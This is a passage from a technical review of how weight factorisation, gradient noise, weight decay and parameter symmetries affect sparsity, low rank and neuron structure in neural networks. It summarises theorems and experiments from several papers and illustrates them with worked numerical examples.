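For small $z$, $q$ is close to $z^2/4$, so training with a large $\alpha$ selects the solution with the smallest sum of squares. For large $z$, $q$ grows like $|z|\log|z|$. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the sum of the $q$ terms becomes proportional to the sum of absolute values, so training selects the L1 solution.

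Starting with very small weights can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. If only $r$ of $d$ inputs matter and the inputs are random, training needs on the order of $r\log d$ examples with very small initial weights, compared with on the order of $d$ with large ones, even though both fit the training examples equally well.

The starting values may have to be very small for this to work. The example above is easy because one input is twice the other. With inputs of 1.1 and 1 and a correct output of 1.1, the L1 solution is still $(1,0)$, but $\alpha=0.001$ leads to about $(0.79, 0.23)$. Getting the second weight below 0.01 takes an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-11}$. Woodworth and colleagues prove that an exponentially small $\alpha$ is enough for two factors and that some problems require an $\alpha$ that small. Gradients also vanish near zero, so smaller starting values slow training. In their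 experiments with deep ReLU networks, standard starting values were right at the edge of the regime with no such preference for sparsity, so ordinary networks may not get much sparsity from this mechanism.

### When more redundancy helps and when it hurts

With weight decay, $D$ factors act as an $L_{2/D}$ penalty. Woodworth and colleagues show that without weight decay, training approaches the L1 solution for every $D$ of two or more as the starting values shrink towards zero. Three or more factors make this solution easier to reach because the required starting size shrinks only polynomially, so reasonable starting values can give nearly optimal sparse regression.

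These results use squared-error loss, but Woodworth and colleagues note that the $L_{2/D}$ preference returns with the logistic loss, which is common in classification. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) showed that a classifier trained for an unlimited time reaches the sparse type of solution even when its starting weights are very large. If a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, its weights keep growing, so any starting value eventually becomes small by comparison, though real training may end long before then.

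A small starting product is not enough to make the weights sparse if the factors are unbalanced. With $u=1$ and $v=0.000001$, the product is tiny, but $u^2+v^2$ is about 1, so the weight moves as fast as an ordinary one. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) measures imbalance by a number $s$ between $-1$ and 1, which is 0 for balanced factors. Imbalance has the same effect as multiplying the starting scale by $(1+s^2)/(1-s^2)$, or about 9.5 at $s=0.9$. In the paper's experiments on a sparse target, balanced factors gave the lowest test error.

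Adding products has a similar effect. Suppose each weight is a sum of $k$ products, $w=\sum_j u_jv_j$. Then $w$ changes at speed $(a-w)\sum_j(u_j^2+v_j^2)$. With many products, the sum of squares is large from the start, and each factor has to change only a little to fit the data. The sum of squares therefore stays almost constant and similar across weights, so the weights train much as they do in ordinary regression. Woodworth and colleagues find that, for random starting values of typical size $\alpha$, the preference for sparsity depends on $\alpha^2k$. Keeping the same preference with 100 products instead of 1 therefore requires starting values ten times smaller.

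Multiplying more factors together makes the sparse solution easier to reach, while adding more products in parallel makes it harder. Both add surplus parameters, which is a problem for the broad claim that redundancy makes networks sparse.

### Stopping early on noisy data

Fitting every example exactly is a mistake when the data are noisy, so the temporary sparsity described earlier becomes useful. *Implicit Regularization for Optimal Sparse Recovery* (Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini, 2019) studies linear regression with many more inputs than examples, where only a few true weights are non-zero. It uses the difference-of-squares model with no penalty. Weights that matter grow exponentially from their small start, while weights that only fit noise grow more slowly. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the useful weights have time to grow large before the others become noticeable.

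At the right stopping time, the useful weights are provably as accurate as the noise allows, and every other weight is at most about $\sqrt\alpha$. In most of the paper's simulations $\alpha$ was $10^{-12}$, which keeps the useless weights to about a millionth, compared with true weights of 1. Training for more steps lets in more weights, roughly as increasing $1/\lambda$ does in the lasso.

The two methods still behave differently. The lasso makes many weights non-zero together and pulls each surviving weight towards zero, while early stopping tends to fit the weights one at a time and lets the large ones reach their full size. In the simulations, when the smallest true weight was clearly larger than the noise, the early-stopped model was about as accurate as least squares fitted using only the weights that were truly non-zero. The lasso was less accurate, even though Vaškevičius and colleagues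 chose its penalty using the true weights and chose the stopping time using only held-out data.

The proof makes the demanding assumption that the inputs in any small group are almost uncorrelated. It also requires the number of examples to grow with the square of the number of non-zero weights. Simulations suggested that both requirements are stricter than necessary.

Zhao, Yang and He (2019), in *Implicit Regularization via Hadamard Product Over-Parametrization in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, used plain products $uv$ and also obtained a nearly sparse solution from small starting values and early stopping. *Implicit Sparse Regularization* (2021) extended the theory to any number of factors. It also cites experiments in which gradient descent overfitted the noise unless it stopped early. The bias towards sparse solutions is therefore real, but it does not protect against overfitting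 if training runs to the end.

### Why ordinary gradient descent misses sparse targets

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the strongest recent argument for factorisation. In *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, they prove that a large class of methods finds sparse targets inefficiently, even when examples outnumber inputs.

A learning algorithm is rotation invariant if rotating the training inputs and the test input together leaves its prediction unchanged. Gradient descent has this property on a plain linear model when it starts from zero, and on a fully connected network when the first-layer weights start from a distribution with no preferred direction. Suppose the answer depends on one input out of 100. After a rotation of the axes, the same answer depends a little on all 100. A rotation-invariant algorithm performs equally well on both versions,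 so it cannot take advantage of the fact that only one input matters in the original.

Ghosh and colleagues consider yes-or-no labels sampled from the probabilities of a linear model with $d$ inputs and $s$ non-zero weights. They prove that, with $n$ examples, every rotation-invariant algorithm has an excess risk (its expected loss minus the best possible) of at least a constant times $(d-1)/n$, even with early stopping. For factored weights $u_iv_i$ that start small and stop early, they derive a rate of $s\log d/n$. Ignoring constants, these are about 0.1 and 0.0005 for 100,000 examples and 10,000 inputs, five of them relevant. If the training data contained the true probabilities instead of sampled labels, ordinary gradient descent would recover the target.

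The theorem behind the faster rate cannot establish that rate, $s\log d/n$, for very large $n$, because its bound on the squared error includes two terms that do not shrink as examples accumulate. One of them is about 3% of the squared length of the true weight vector. The experiments are more encouraging. With 50 inputs, five of them relevant, and 1,000 examples, the factored model had lower validation error than the plain one. As the number of inputs changed, the excess risk of both models scaled roughly as the theory predicts.

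In this argument, factorisation helps by removing the algorithm's rotation invariance. It gives the parameters a rescaling symmetry, but it also makes the individual inputs special. An L1 penalty on ordinary weights also removes rotation invariance. The lower bound therefore shows that learning a sparse target efficiently requires a method that treats the original axes as special, whether or not its weights are redundant. If the target is sparse along some other set of axes, factoring the given weights offers no such advantage.

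### How gradient noise holds factors at zero

The results so far assume smooth training from small initial weights. Noise can also produce sparsity, and it can keep a weight near zero even when a larger value would fit the full dataset better.

Suppose half of the batches fit best with $w=9$ and the other half with $w=-7$, so the best value overall is 1. When the two factors of $w$ are equal and close to zero, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies both by about $1+9\eta$ or $1-7\eta$, depending on the batch. At $\eta=0.1$ the multipliers are 1.9 and 0.3. Their average is 1.1, so the average factor grows. But one step of each kind multiplies a factor by $1.9\times0.3=0.57$, so the typical factor shrinks.

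After 100 steps, the average value under this rule is nearly 14,000 times the starting value, but a run with 50 steps of each kind ends at less than a trillionth of it. Fewer than one run in 1,000 ends above its starting value, and those few account for the high average. For an ordinary weight, the noise is added instead of multiplied, so a weight at zero would jump to 0.9 or $-0.7$ in one step.

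Whether the typical factor shrinks to zero depends on the learning rate. At $\eta=0.01$ the multipliers are 1.09 and 0.93. Their product is 1.014, so the typical factor moves away from zero. Just above $\eta=2/63$, or about 0.032, the product falls below 1 and the typical factor shrinks towards zero.

Ziyin gives the general condition. Let $h$ be the curvature of the loss at zero for a given batch, along the direction in which the factors would grow. It is negative when the batch pushes the factors away from zero. Without weight decay, the factors collapse to zero if $\mathbb{E}[\log|1-\eta h|]<0$, which for small learning rates is approximately

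$$\eta>\frac{-2\,\mathbb{E}[h]}{\mathbb{E}[h^2]}.$$

In the example, $h$ is $-9$ or 7, so the formula gives $2/65$, or about 0.031, close to the exact value. A weight with no average effect on the loss has $\mathbb{E}[h]=0$, so any amount of noise holds it at zero. A useful weight has a higher threshold, which rises with its signal and falls with the noise. Noisy training therefore tends to remove the weights that help least consistently across batches.

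The condition applies only to factors that are already near zero, and it assumes that the rest of the model changes slowly. It does not explain how a large weight shrinks to near zero.

### The regression test with and without factors

Ziyin tested the prediction on linear regression with 200 inputs. Training ran for 100,000 steps, each on one new example, without weight decay or momentum. Ordinary regression did not become sparse at any learning rate. When Ziyin replaced each weight with a product of two weights, the solution became sparser as the learning rate rose. Only the factorisation differed, so this is good evidence that redundancy can cause sparsity without a penalty.

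All 200 true weights in this test were $1/200$, however, so every zero in the solution was an error. If the inputs and the label noise have unit variance and the loss is half the squared error, the approximate condition predicts collapse at learning rates above about 0.01. This threshold is the same for every weight because all are equally useful. The experiment shows that noise can make a factored model sparse, but not that the surviving weights are the important ones. Ziyin says that such constraints reduce what a network can express, though they can also help it ignore noisy features.

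The effect may extend to whole neurons. Ziyin credits Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) with showing that large learning rates can attract fully connected networks towards the solutions of smaller networks, an effect they called stochastic collapse. Two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical, and noise can pull similar neurons into that state. The network then has fewer distinct neurons, but the duplicates need not have any zero weights.

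It is harder to say how much of this happens in large networks. Kolb and colleagues needed high learning rates, which fits the noise explanation, but they also used weight decay. Xu and colleagues got mixed results when they removed weight decay, which suggests that noise is not always an adequate substitute for a penalty.

### Weights that cannot recover

A weight that noise has pushed to zero may be unable to return when it becomes useful. Ziyin tested this by training a linear model with 100 inputs on ten datasets in succession, carrying the weights over each time. The number of parameters with vanishing gradients rose steadily from one dataset to the next in the factored model, but stayed minimal in the ordinary model. All ten datasets came from the same rule, in which every input mattered equally, so the increase was not due to a change in what the model had to learn.

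Adding weak random noise to every gradient, whatever the parameter's value, let the factors move away from zero. Adding a small fixed random number to each parameter, which breaks the symmetry, also worked. Both results are further evidence that the symmetry traps the weights. They also weaken the case for treating zeros as a sign that training has found the right structure, since the zeros here were lost capacity.

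### Getting the same preference without extra parameters

If sparsity comes from large weights moving faster than small ones, an optimiser can create that difference directly. Jacobs, Gadhikar and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization*, do this with a method called HAM. After each ordinary training step, HAM multiplies every weight $w$ by

$$\exp\!\big(-\eta\,(c\,\operatorname{sign}(w)\,g+\beta)\big),$$

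where $g$ is the gradient, $c$ sets the strength of the effect and $\beta$ adds a form of weight decay. With $\beta=0$ and very small steps, the speed of a weight is $1+c|w|$ times its ordinary speed. HAM needs no second set of parameters and uses no extra memory.

For linear regression started from zero, Jacobs and colleagues prove that the preferred solution moves from the smallest sum of squares to the smallest sum of absolute values as $c$ grows. In the earlier example with inputs 2 and 1, $c=200$ gives about $(0.97, 0.06)$. A diagonal linear network would need starting values somewhat below 0.1 to match that. Redundancy can therefore produce the preference for a small sum of absolute values, but it isn't necessary.

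A factored weight changes slowly near zero, which helps keep it there but also makes it hard for the weight to change sign. HAM never moves a weight more slowly than ordinary training does, so weights can cross zero easily but are less likely to stay there. Strongly favouring sparsity would require a very large $c$, and therefore a much smaller learning rate. Jacobs and colleagues therefore describe HAM as less suited to producing full sparsity by itself and recommend combining it with other methods.

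They tested those combinations on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a larger image classifier than the ResNet-18 discussed earlier. AC/DC, a method that alternates between training all the weights and training a pruned subset, reached 72.6% accuracy with 95% of the weights removed. Adding HAM raised this to 75.5%, although the zeros still came from pruning. They list 69.5% for Ziyin and Wang's two-factor method at the same sparsity. HAM also improved a network with no pruning, from 76.7% to 77.5%, so some of its benefit probably comes from making training easier in general.

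## The case that parameter symmetries create structure

In Ziyin's theory of mirror symmetries, the zeros in factored weights are one case of a more general effect. If a loss has such a symmetry, enough weight decay moves training to a solution that is its own mirror image. These solutions all have some simple structure, but only rescaling symmetry makes the weights themselves zero. Rotation symmetry leads to low-rank matrices and permutation symmetry leads to identical neurons, both of which can occur in a network with no zero weights.

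### The mirror symmetry theorem

A loss $\ell_0$ has a mirror symmetry if reflecting the parameters leaves it the same for every example. For a single mirror at right angles to a unit vector $n$, this means

$$\ell_0(w)=\ell_0\big((I-2nn^\top)w\big).$$

Some symmetries reflect the parameters in several directions at once. Ziyin makes these directions the columns of a matrix $O$ and replaces $nn^\top$ with $OO^\top$. The parameters are on the mirror when $O^\top w=0$. For example, if swapping two weights leaves the loss unchanged, then $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ are reflections of each other, and the mirror is the line $w_1=w_2$, which contains their midpoint $(2,2)$.

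The theorem has four parts, in which $\ell_\gamma$ is the loss with weight decay of strength $\gamma$:

1. On the mirror, the gradient points along it. If $O^\top w=0$, then $O^\top\nabla\ell_\gamma=0$ for any $\gamma$.
2. On the mirror, the curvature of the loss separates into one part along the mirror and one part at right angles to it, with no interaction between them.
3. For any point off the mirror, there is a $\gamma_0$ above which the nearest point on the mirror has a lower penalised loss: $\ell_\gamma((I-OO^\top)w)<\ell_\gamma(w)$ for all $\gamma>\gamma_0$.
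4. There is a $\gamma_1$ above which every minimum of $\ell_\gamma$ is on the mirror.

Part 3 follows from Pythagoras. If $w$ is at distance $s$ from the mirror, moving it to the nearest point on the mirror lowers the sum of squares by $s^2$. For example, going from $(3,1)$ to $(2,2)$ lowers it from 10 to 8. The move may raise the data loss, but by an amount that doesn't depend on $\gamma$, so it lowers the penalised loss once $\gamma$ exceeds that amount divided by $s^2$. For part 4, a large enough $\gamma$ makes the penalised loss bowl-shaped, with a single minimum. The reflection of a minimum is also a minimum, so the single minimum must lie on the mirror. The bowl shape depends on a limit to how sharply the data loss can curve downwards, which holds in any bounded region.

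Part 1 doesn't depend on weight decay. The loss is the same at distance $s$ on either side of the mirror, so its slope across the mirror is zero at $s=0$. Since this is true for every example, neither the average gradient nor the noise in SGD can push the parameters off the mirror once they are on it. Close to the mirror, the loss varies with $s^2$, which leads to the noise condition in the previous section.

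The same fact means that the penalty takes an L1 form for every mirror symmetry. Let $s$ be the distance from the mirror and $z=s^2$. The penalty on this distance is then $\gamma|z|$, and the data loss changes in proportion to $z$ near zero. Ziyin therefore calls the solutions sparse, but the quantity that becomes zero is the distance from the mirror.

The theorem does not give the amount of weight decay a given problem needs. A factored weight $uv$ has two mirrors, $u=v$ and $u=-v$. In the earlier example with a best value of 2 and $\lambda=0.5$, both factors settle at about 1.22, so they lie on the first mirror but not the second. With a best value of 0.3 and the same $\lambda$, both settle at zero, where the mirrors cross. Any amount of weight decay balances the factors, but it drives them to zero only when the penalty is stronger than the signal in the data.

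### Zeros, low rank and identical neurons

The theorem has three main corollaries.

| Symmetry | Typical place | Solution on the mirror | Are weights zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Factored weights | Both factors are zero | Yes |
| Rotation | Products of two matrices, as in attention | Matrices of low rank | Not usually |
| Permutation | Neurons in the same layer | Identical neurons | Not usually |

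Rescaling symmetry can also remove a whole neuron. Linear and tanh neurons allow a scaling factor of $-1$, which flips the signs of all their incoming and outgoing weights. This flip leaves the weights unchanged only when they are all zero. ReLU neurons allow only positive factors, so they lack this sign-flip symmetry, and any pressure towards zero has to be explained by the earlier balancing argument for factors.

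Rotation symmetry means that multiplying a weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect, leaves the loss unchanged. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A two-by-two matrix of ones has rank 1 because its output always lies on one line, yet none of its entries is zero. The zero is among its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each independent direction. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared singular values, so it favours setting some of them to zero. The resulting low-rank matrix is easier to compress, but a person might see no structure in its individual entries.

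Permutation symmetry can even lead away from sparsity. Ziyin gives an example with two weights that should add up to 1. The data loss is $(w_1+w_2-1)^2$, to which weight decay adds $\gamma(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. At the minimum of the total, both derivatives are zero. Subtracting one from the other gives $\gamma(w_1-w_2)=0$, so the weights are equal, and substituting back gives $w_1=w_2=1/(2+\gamma)$. Both weights shrink from 0.4 at $\gamma=0.5$ to about 0.0098 at $\gamma=100$, but they don't reach zero at any penalty strength.

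Without weight decay, the sparse pair $(1,0)$ would be one of the best solutions, because any pair that adds up to 1 fits perfectly. With $\gamma=0.5$, the penalised loss is 0.5 at $(1,0)$ and 0.2 at $(0.4,0.4)$, so minimising it leads to the solution with no zeros. Two identical neurons can still be merged by adding their outgoing weights, so the network is simpler than it looks. But someone has to find and merge the duplicates, and counting zero weights would not reveal them.

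Batch normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, makes a layer's output independent of the overall size of its weights. This parameter symmetry contains no reflection, so the theorem predicts no structure from it.

### Low rank and matching neurons in experiments

Ziyin tested the prediction about rotation on a model that multiplies its input by two 200-by-200 matrices, $f(x)=WUx$. Training used SGD on one new example at a time, without weight decay. The solutions had lower rank when the learning rate was larger or the labels noisier. When Ziyin changed the model to $(I+W)(I+U)x$, which adds a direct path from input to output, the matrices always kept full rank.

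Ziyin takes this as evidence that the symmetry caused the low rank, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the changed model still has the symmetry, in a shifted position. If $A=I+W$ and $B=I+U$, the changed model is again a plain product $AB$, and without weight decay SGD updates $A$ and $B$ exactly as it would update $W$ and $U$ in the original. The two models differ in where training starts, and adding the identity matrix probably starts it further from the low-rank solutions. The target in this test was also a multiple of the identity matrix, which has full rank, so losing any direction added error.

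An experiment with small transformers gives better evidence. Ziyin trained models with one or two attention layers to infer a linear rule from 49 examples in their input. The ranks of the query and key matrices fell as weight decay increased. The two ranks moved together within a layer but did not match across layers. The theory predicts this pattern because the symmetry links only query and key matrices in the same layer.

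To study permutation symmetry, Ziyin trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured how strongly the 128 neurons in its second-to-last layer correlated with one another over 2,000 test images. The neurons formed blocks that fired together when the network was trained with weight decay, but such blocks were rare without it. The blocks appeared both before and after the activation function, so they are less likely to be an artefact of a nearly linear layer. However, neurons can fire together without having the same weights, so this is only indirect evidence for identical neurons.

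### Adding a symmetry on purpose

Ziyin also proposes adding an artificial symmetry to a network to obtain a chosen constraint. The method, called DCS (differentiable constraint by symmetry), separates the parameters into those that should preferably be zero and those that should be left alone. If $P$ is the projection onto the first group, it replaces the parameters by

$$T(w,u,v)=(I-P)v+(Pw)\odot(Pu)$$

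and applies weight decay to $w$ and $u$. If $P$ covers everything, this is ordinary two-factor training.

The constraint can also be that two weights are equal, rather than that one weight is zero. To encourage this, we can write the weights as $m+d$ and $m-d$, and replace the half-difference $d$ by a product $pq$. For example, if the loss is $\frac12(\theta_1-1)^2+\frac12(\theta_2-0.8)^2$ with a penalty of $\alpha(p^2+q^2)$, the half-difference shrinks to $0.1-\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is below 0.1. When $\alpha$ is 0.1 or above, the half-difference is zero and both weights are exactly 0.9. The change of coordinates is necessary because applying the formula directly to $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ would multiply the wrong entries together and make the weights equal regardless of the data.

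Ziyin tested the simplest version of DCS on a real network, a ResNet-18, by writing every weight as a product of two parameters. The factored and ordinary networks both reached about 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a similar training time. The factored network was very sparse, and setting parameters smaller than one millionth to zero had no discernible effect. This shows that symmetry is a practical way to impose structure that a designer has chosen, but it is not evidence that the symmetries already present in ordinary networks produce useful structure.

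### A general theory of learning based on symmetry

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious claim in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, an earlier version of the paper that proposes symmetry as a unifying principle. A symmetry is unbroken when applying it leaves the parameters unchanged, as when two identical neurons are swapped. It breaks when the neurons become different, and training restores it if they become identical again. The main hypothesis, which has three parts, is that these changes largely determine how networks learn, how complex they become and what their layers represent.

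The dynamics hypothesis is that learning proceeds in jumps from one symmetry to another. Ziyin and colleagues trained five-layer networks from very small weights, so the neurons started out almost identical. The loss stayed level for long periods and dropped quickly around the times pairs of neurons separated. This fits the hypothesis, but the timing alone does not show that the separations caused the drops, because neurons have to become different before a network can compute anything complicated, whatever drives learning.

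The complexity hypothesis is that training settles on as much symmetry as the task allows. In small networks and transformers, more neurons ended up nearly identical when the target function was simpler or the labels noisier. Ziyin and colleagues also conjecture that, after training with weight decay or gradient noise, any two neurons are either identical or at least some minimum distance apart, though they prove only a special case. If the conjecture is right, a layer could have only a limited number of different neurons, however wide it was. A very wide network would then behave like a much smaller one, but its surplus neurons would be copies.

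The representation hypothesis is that networks need parameter symmetry to learn abstract, general representations. The strongest support is a theorem about deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. It assumes that training has reached a perfect solution and the noise has settled into equilibrium. Under those conditions, two networks of different sizes learn matching representations in all their hidden layers, even from differently transformed inputs. The result has not yet been proved for nonlinear networks.

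Ziyin and colleagues call on researchers to confirm or refute the three hypotheses. They acknowledge that symmetry alone is usually not enough, since most of their examples also need weight decay or noise, and that some of the phenomena can occur without symmetry. None of the hypotheses is about whether a person could understand the resulting neurons. Zhao and colleagues are more modest in their survey, describing symmetry as one useful mathematical approach among several.

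### Symmetries that make training easier

Sareen and colleagues find that the symmetries that come with extra neurons can also speed up training. They start from splitting, in which several copies of a neuron share its outgoing weight, and prove that it can even out the curvature of the loss. This makes gradient descent faster because the steepest direction limits the learning rate.

For example, suppose the loss has curvature 16 along a neuron's incoming weight and 1 along its outgoing weight, with no interaction between the two. If we replace the neuron with four copies, each with a quarter of the outgoing weight, the curvature becomes $16/4=4$ along the direction that moves all the incoming weights together and $1\times4=4$ along the direction that moves all the outgoing weights together. The largest curvature falls from 16 to 4, so training can take steps four times as large. The other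 directions, which only redistribute the outgoing weight among the copies, are flat.

Sareen and colleagues also prove that, in sufficiently wide networks, adding neurons makes random starting weights more likely to be close to a perfect solution. They do not prove that gradient descent finds such a solution. In experiments where "student" networks learned to imitate a smaller "teacher", wider students had more even curvature and converged in fewer steps.

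These easier solutions are not sparse. When a student with ten neurons learned to match a teacher with two, eight of its neurons copied the teacher's, forming one group for each teacher neuron. The outgoing weights in each group added up to that teacher neuron's outgoing weight. The other two neurons were active, but their outgoing weights cancelled. All ten neurons had non-zero weights, though two were enough. Sareen and colleagues used an activation function for which symmetry relates all the perfect solutions, so the result shows clearly what redundancy does when no penalty favours smaller weights.

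### Experiments that remove symmetries

If symmetry causes a structure, removing the symmetry should make the structure disappear. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman and colleagues, 2024) introduced two ways to test such effects. One fixes some of each neuron's incoming weights at random values, with a different set for each neuron, so the neurons are no longer interchangeable. The other uses an activation function that mixes neurons through a fixed random matrix.

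The first experiment averaged the weights of two independently trained networks. With standard ResNets of eight times the usual width on CIFAR-10, the averaged network had a test loss 2.64 higher than the mean of the originals. Matching the two networks' neurons before averaging reduced the difference to 0.51, and holding some weights fixed during training reduced it to 0.03 without any matching. The loss also fell steadily along the straight line from starting weights to trained weights in all 300 networks with fixed weights, but in only 26% of the standard ones.

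So parameter symmetries affect the shape of the loss, but Lim and colleagues did not measure sparsity, and they list interpretability among the topics they did not explore extensively. Their more effective method also changes more than the symmetry. It fixes some weights, which have to be much larger than ordinary starting weights (for example, about 1 instead of 0.03), and leaves fewer to train.

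Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, use a gentler method called syre. It adds a small fixed random number to every parameter inside the loss and applies ordinary weight decay to the parameters without that number:

$$\ell_{\mathrm r}(\theta,x)=\ell(\theta+\theta_0,x)+\gamma\|\theta\|^2.$$

The offset $\theta_0$ alone would only move the mirrors. Combining it with weight decay removes the symmetries, because weight decay pulls the parameters towards a point that is not on the moved mirrors. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this almost surely removes every reflection symmetry if the symmetries can be listed one by one. Rotation symmetries produce too many mirrors to list, so removing them requires a slightly different weight decay for each parameter.

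The most relevant test for sparsity is linear regression with 200 factored weights. Standard SGD collapsed to solutions in which some pairs of factors were zero, while syre avoided them throughout training. This supports the view that symmetry causes those zeros. Fixing 30% of the weights, as Lim and colleagues suggest, did not prevent the collapse. But the fixed values had a standard deviation of only 0.1, and Lim and colleagues had found that small fixed values don't break symmetries well.

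Another test trained a small network on MNIST, starting with some of its hidden neurons identical. Ordinary training stayed stuck under both SGD and Adam, and the final loss was higher when more neurons started out identical. With syre, the number of identical neurons at the start did not affect the result. This is direct evidence for the trap that part 1 of the theorem predicts, although networks don't normally start with identical neurons.

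In ordinary training the symmetries seem to matter less. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had almost the same accuracy with small offsets as without them. Removing symmetries had a larger effect in a network trained without labels on CIFAR-100. Without syre, 70% of the directions in the last layer were practically unused, and a classifier using that layer reached 22.2% accuracy. With syre, none were unused, and accuracy rose to about 32%. In the ordinary network, a classifier using the layer before the final block reached 46.8%. By subtraction, symmetry accounts for roughly two-fifths of the gap between the two layers, or about half according to Ziyin and colleagues, and something else causes the rest.

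The 2025 hypothesis paper applied syre to neural collapse, in which all images of a class produce nearly the same activations in a network's last layers. In a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the differences between activations for images of the same class almost vanished, but with syre they remained clearly visible. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that neural collapse requires permutation symmetry. This seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a single architecture, especially since syre weakened the effect without eliminating it, and the activations still varied mostly along ten main directions, one for each class.

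A symmetry can also persist after it has been formally removed, because a network only processes a limited range of inputs, as Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*. Suppose a neuron has no connection to one pixel, but a neighbouring pixel always has the same brightness. The neuron can use the neighbour instead, so it can still produce the same output as a neuron connected to both. If the neighbour is always a tenth as bright, this requires a weight ten times as large, which weight decay discourages.

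Bürgin and colleagues therefore measure how small each neuron's weights can be while still computing a given feature. If these minimum sizes are similar across neurons, the neurons remain nearly interchangeable, even though no exact symmetry is left. If they differ enough, separate training runs tend to give the same feature to the same neuron. A symmetry can thus be broken to different degrees. In the two-weight example above, Syre's offsets of 0.01 and $-0.01$ leave the weights nearly equal, only 0.02 apart, whatever the strength of weight decay.

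A structure that persists after researchers remove exact symmetries might still come from approximate ones, so its persistence does not refute the symmetry theory. This makes the theory harder to test, unless researchers measure how interchangeable the neurons still are on the actual data. Bürgin and colleagues also count fixed patterns of zeros among the ways to break permutation symmetry, because neurons with different missing connections are no longer interchangeable. In that case sparsity removes symmetry, which reverses the direction of the original claim.

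### Lost capacity and plasticity

Ziyin and colleagues argue that symmetry creates structure, but they also show that this structure restricts the network. If a reflection symmetry leaves a network's parameters unchanged, gradient descent keeps them that way, and they prove that the network then trains exactly like one with fewer parameters. The number lost equals the number of directions the reflection reverses. For instance, if two neurons with ten weights each become identical, the network has ten fewer parameters to adjust. This helps if the lost parameters would only have fitted noise, but the network also can't use them if the task changes.

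Loss of plasticity is the gradual decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks. It appeared in factored weights in the previous section's regression experiment, and Ziyin and colleagues also found it in ordinary architectures. They trained a small convolutional network on ten versions of MNIST in succession, each with its pixels shuffled differently. The rank of the network's representations and its test accuracy both fell from task to task. With syre, the rank stayed close to its maximum and accuracy stayed about the same across tasks.

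They obtained a similar result with a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk while the ground's friction changed every five million steps. Under the standard training method, performance and rank fell quickly. Weight decay helped, but syre did better, keeping both steady over five runs. A network can thus become simpler in a way that worsens its performance, so low rank or dead weights alone do not show that it has learned the right structure.

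Ziyin and colleagues conclude that symmetry is neither good nor bad in itself. They argue that too much of it slows training and creates traps, while a network with none might have too much capacity and overfit. The evidence that a lack of symmetry leads to overfitting is mixed. Lim and colleagues found that their networks with fewer symmetries could overfit substantially less than standard ones, although having fewer trainable weights may have contributed to that.

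## Whether extra neurons give sparse networks and single-concept neurons

Adding neurons does not reliably make a network sparse. In image classifiers trained without a penalty, wide networks depend on more weights than narrow ones. The clearest example of a wide network learning to use only a few neurons comes from an artificial task with weight decay. Extra neurons are more likely to help separate concepts, because a wider layer can represent more concepts without sharing neurons between them. But concepts can still end up sharing a neuron by chance, and most of the evidence comes from toy models.

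Extra neurons, unlike extra factors, remain in the network after training. If a task needs only a few of them, training must leave the rest unused or someone must remove them.

### Lottery tickets

The best-known argument that large networks contain sparse ones is Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis (2018). They trained a network, pruned its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values, and trained only those. The smaller network could match the full one's accuracy, but it did worse when its weights started from new random values. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its success depended partly on lucky starting values. A wider network contains more subnetworks, so it is more likely to contain a winning ticket.

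Later work found that a wide enough random network already contains a subnetwork that performs well without training. These subnetworks need not be very sparse. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* that when Ramanujan and colleagues searched for such subnetworks, the best ones used about half of the weights.

Both results are about subnetworks that researchers extract from a larger network. The claim about overparameterisation is true only if ordinary training leaves the other weights unused, and neither result shows this.

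### Lucky neurons in parity tasks

Parity tasks show more directly how width can help a network find a sparse rule. A parity task is like a light bulb wired to three of 50 switches, where flipping any one of the three turns the bulb on or off. The network is trained on random settings of all the switches and whether the bulb is on, and has to learn which three matter. There are 19,600 possible sets of three, and knowing one or two of the right switches doesn't help predict whether the bulb is on.

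Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, proved a limit on how cheaply gradient descent can solve this problem. Suppose $k$ of $n$ switches matter, and a network with $r$ parameters trains for $T$ steps. Let $\tau$ be the error in its gradients, which takes about $1/\tau^2$ examples to achieve. If

$$\frac{rT}{\tau^2\delta}\le\frac12\binom{n}{k},$$

then for at least one set of switches, training learns nothing with probability at least $1-\delta$, assuming the gradient errors are as unhelpful as possible. Success therefore requires enough parameters, steps, examples or luck, and more of one can make up for less of another.

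A wider layer is more likely to contain neurons that happen to start in good positions. Edelman and colleagues analyse networks in which each neuron starts with non-zero weights from only $s$ randomly chosen inputs. With 100 switches, four of them relevant ($k=4$), a neuron with 50 inputs includes all four about once in 17 draws. A neuron with 10 inputs does so only about once in 19,000 draws, but when it does, training has far fewer irrelevant inputs to rule out. The number of examples needed grows roughly as $s^{k-1}$, so a neuron with 10 inputs that include all four relevant ones needs about 125 times fewer examples than one with 50.

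They tested this in about 200,000 training runs, with layers of 10 to 100,000 neurons and datasets of 100 to a million examples. At each dataset size, widening the network either raised the success rate or left it unchanged, apart from small differences within the margin of error. This held for both standard and sparse starting values. Wider networks also tended to do better on 16 real classification tasks with tabular data, such as credit records, where many columns may be irrelevant.

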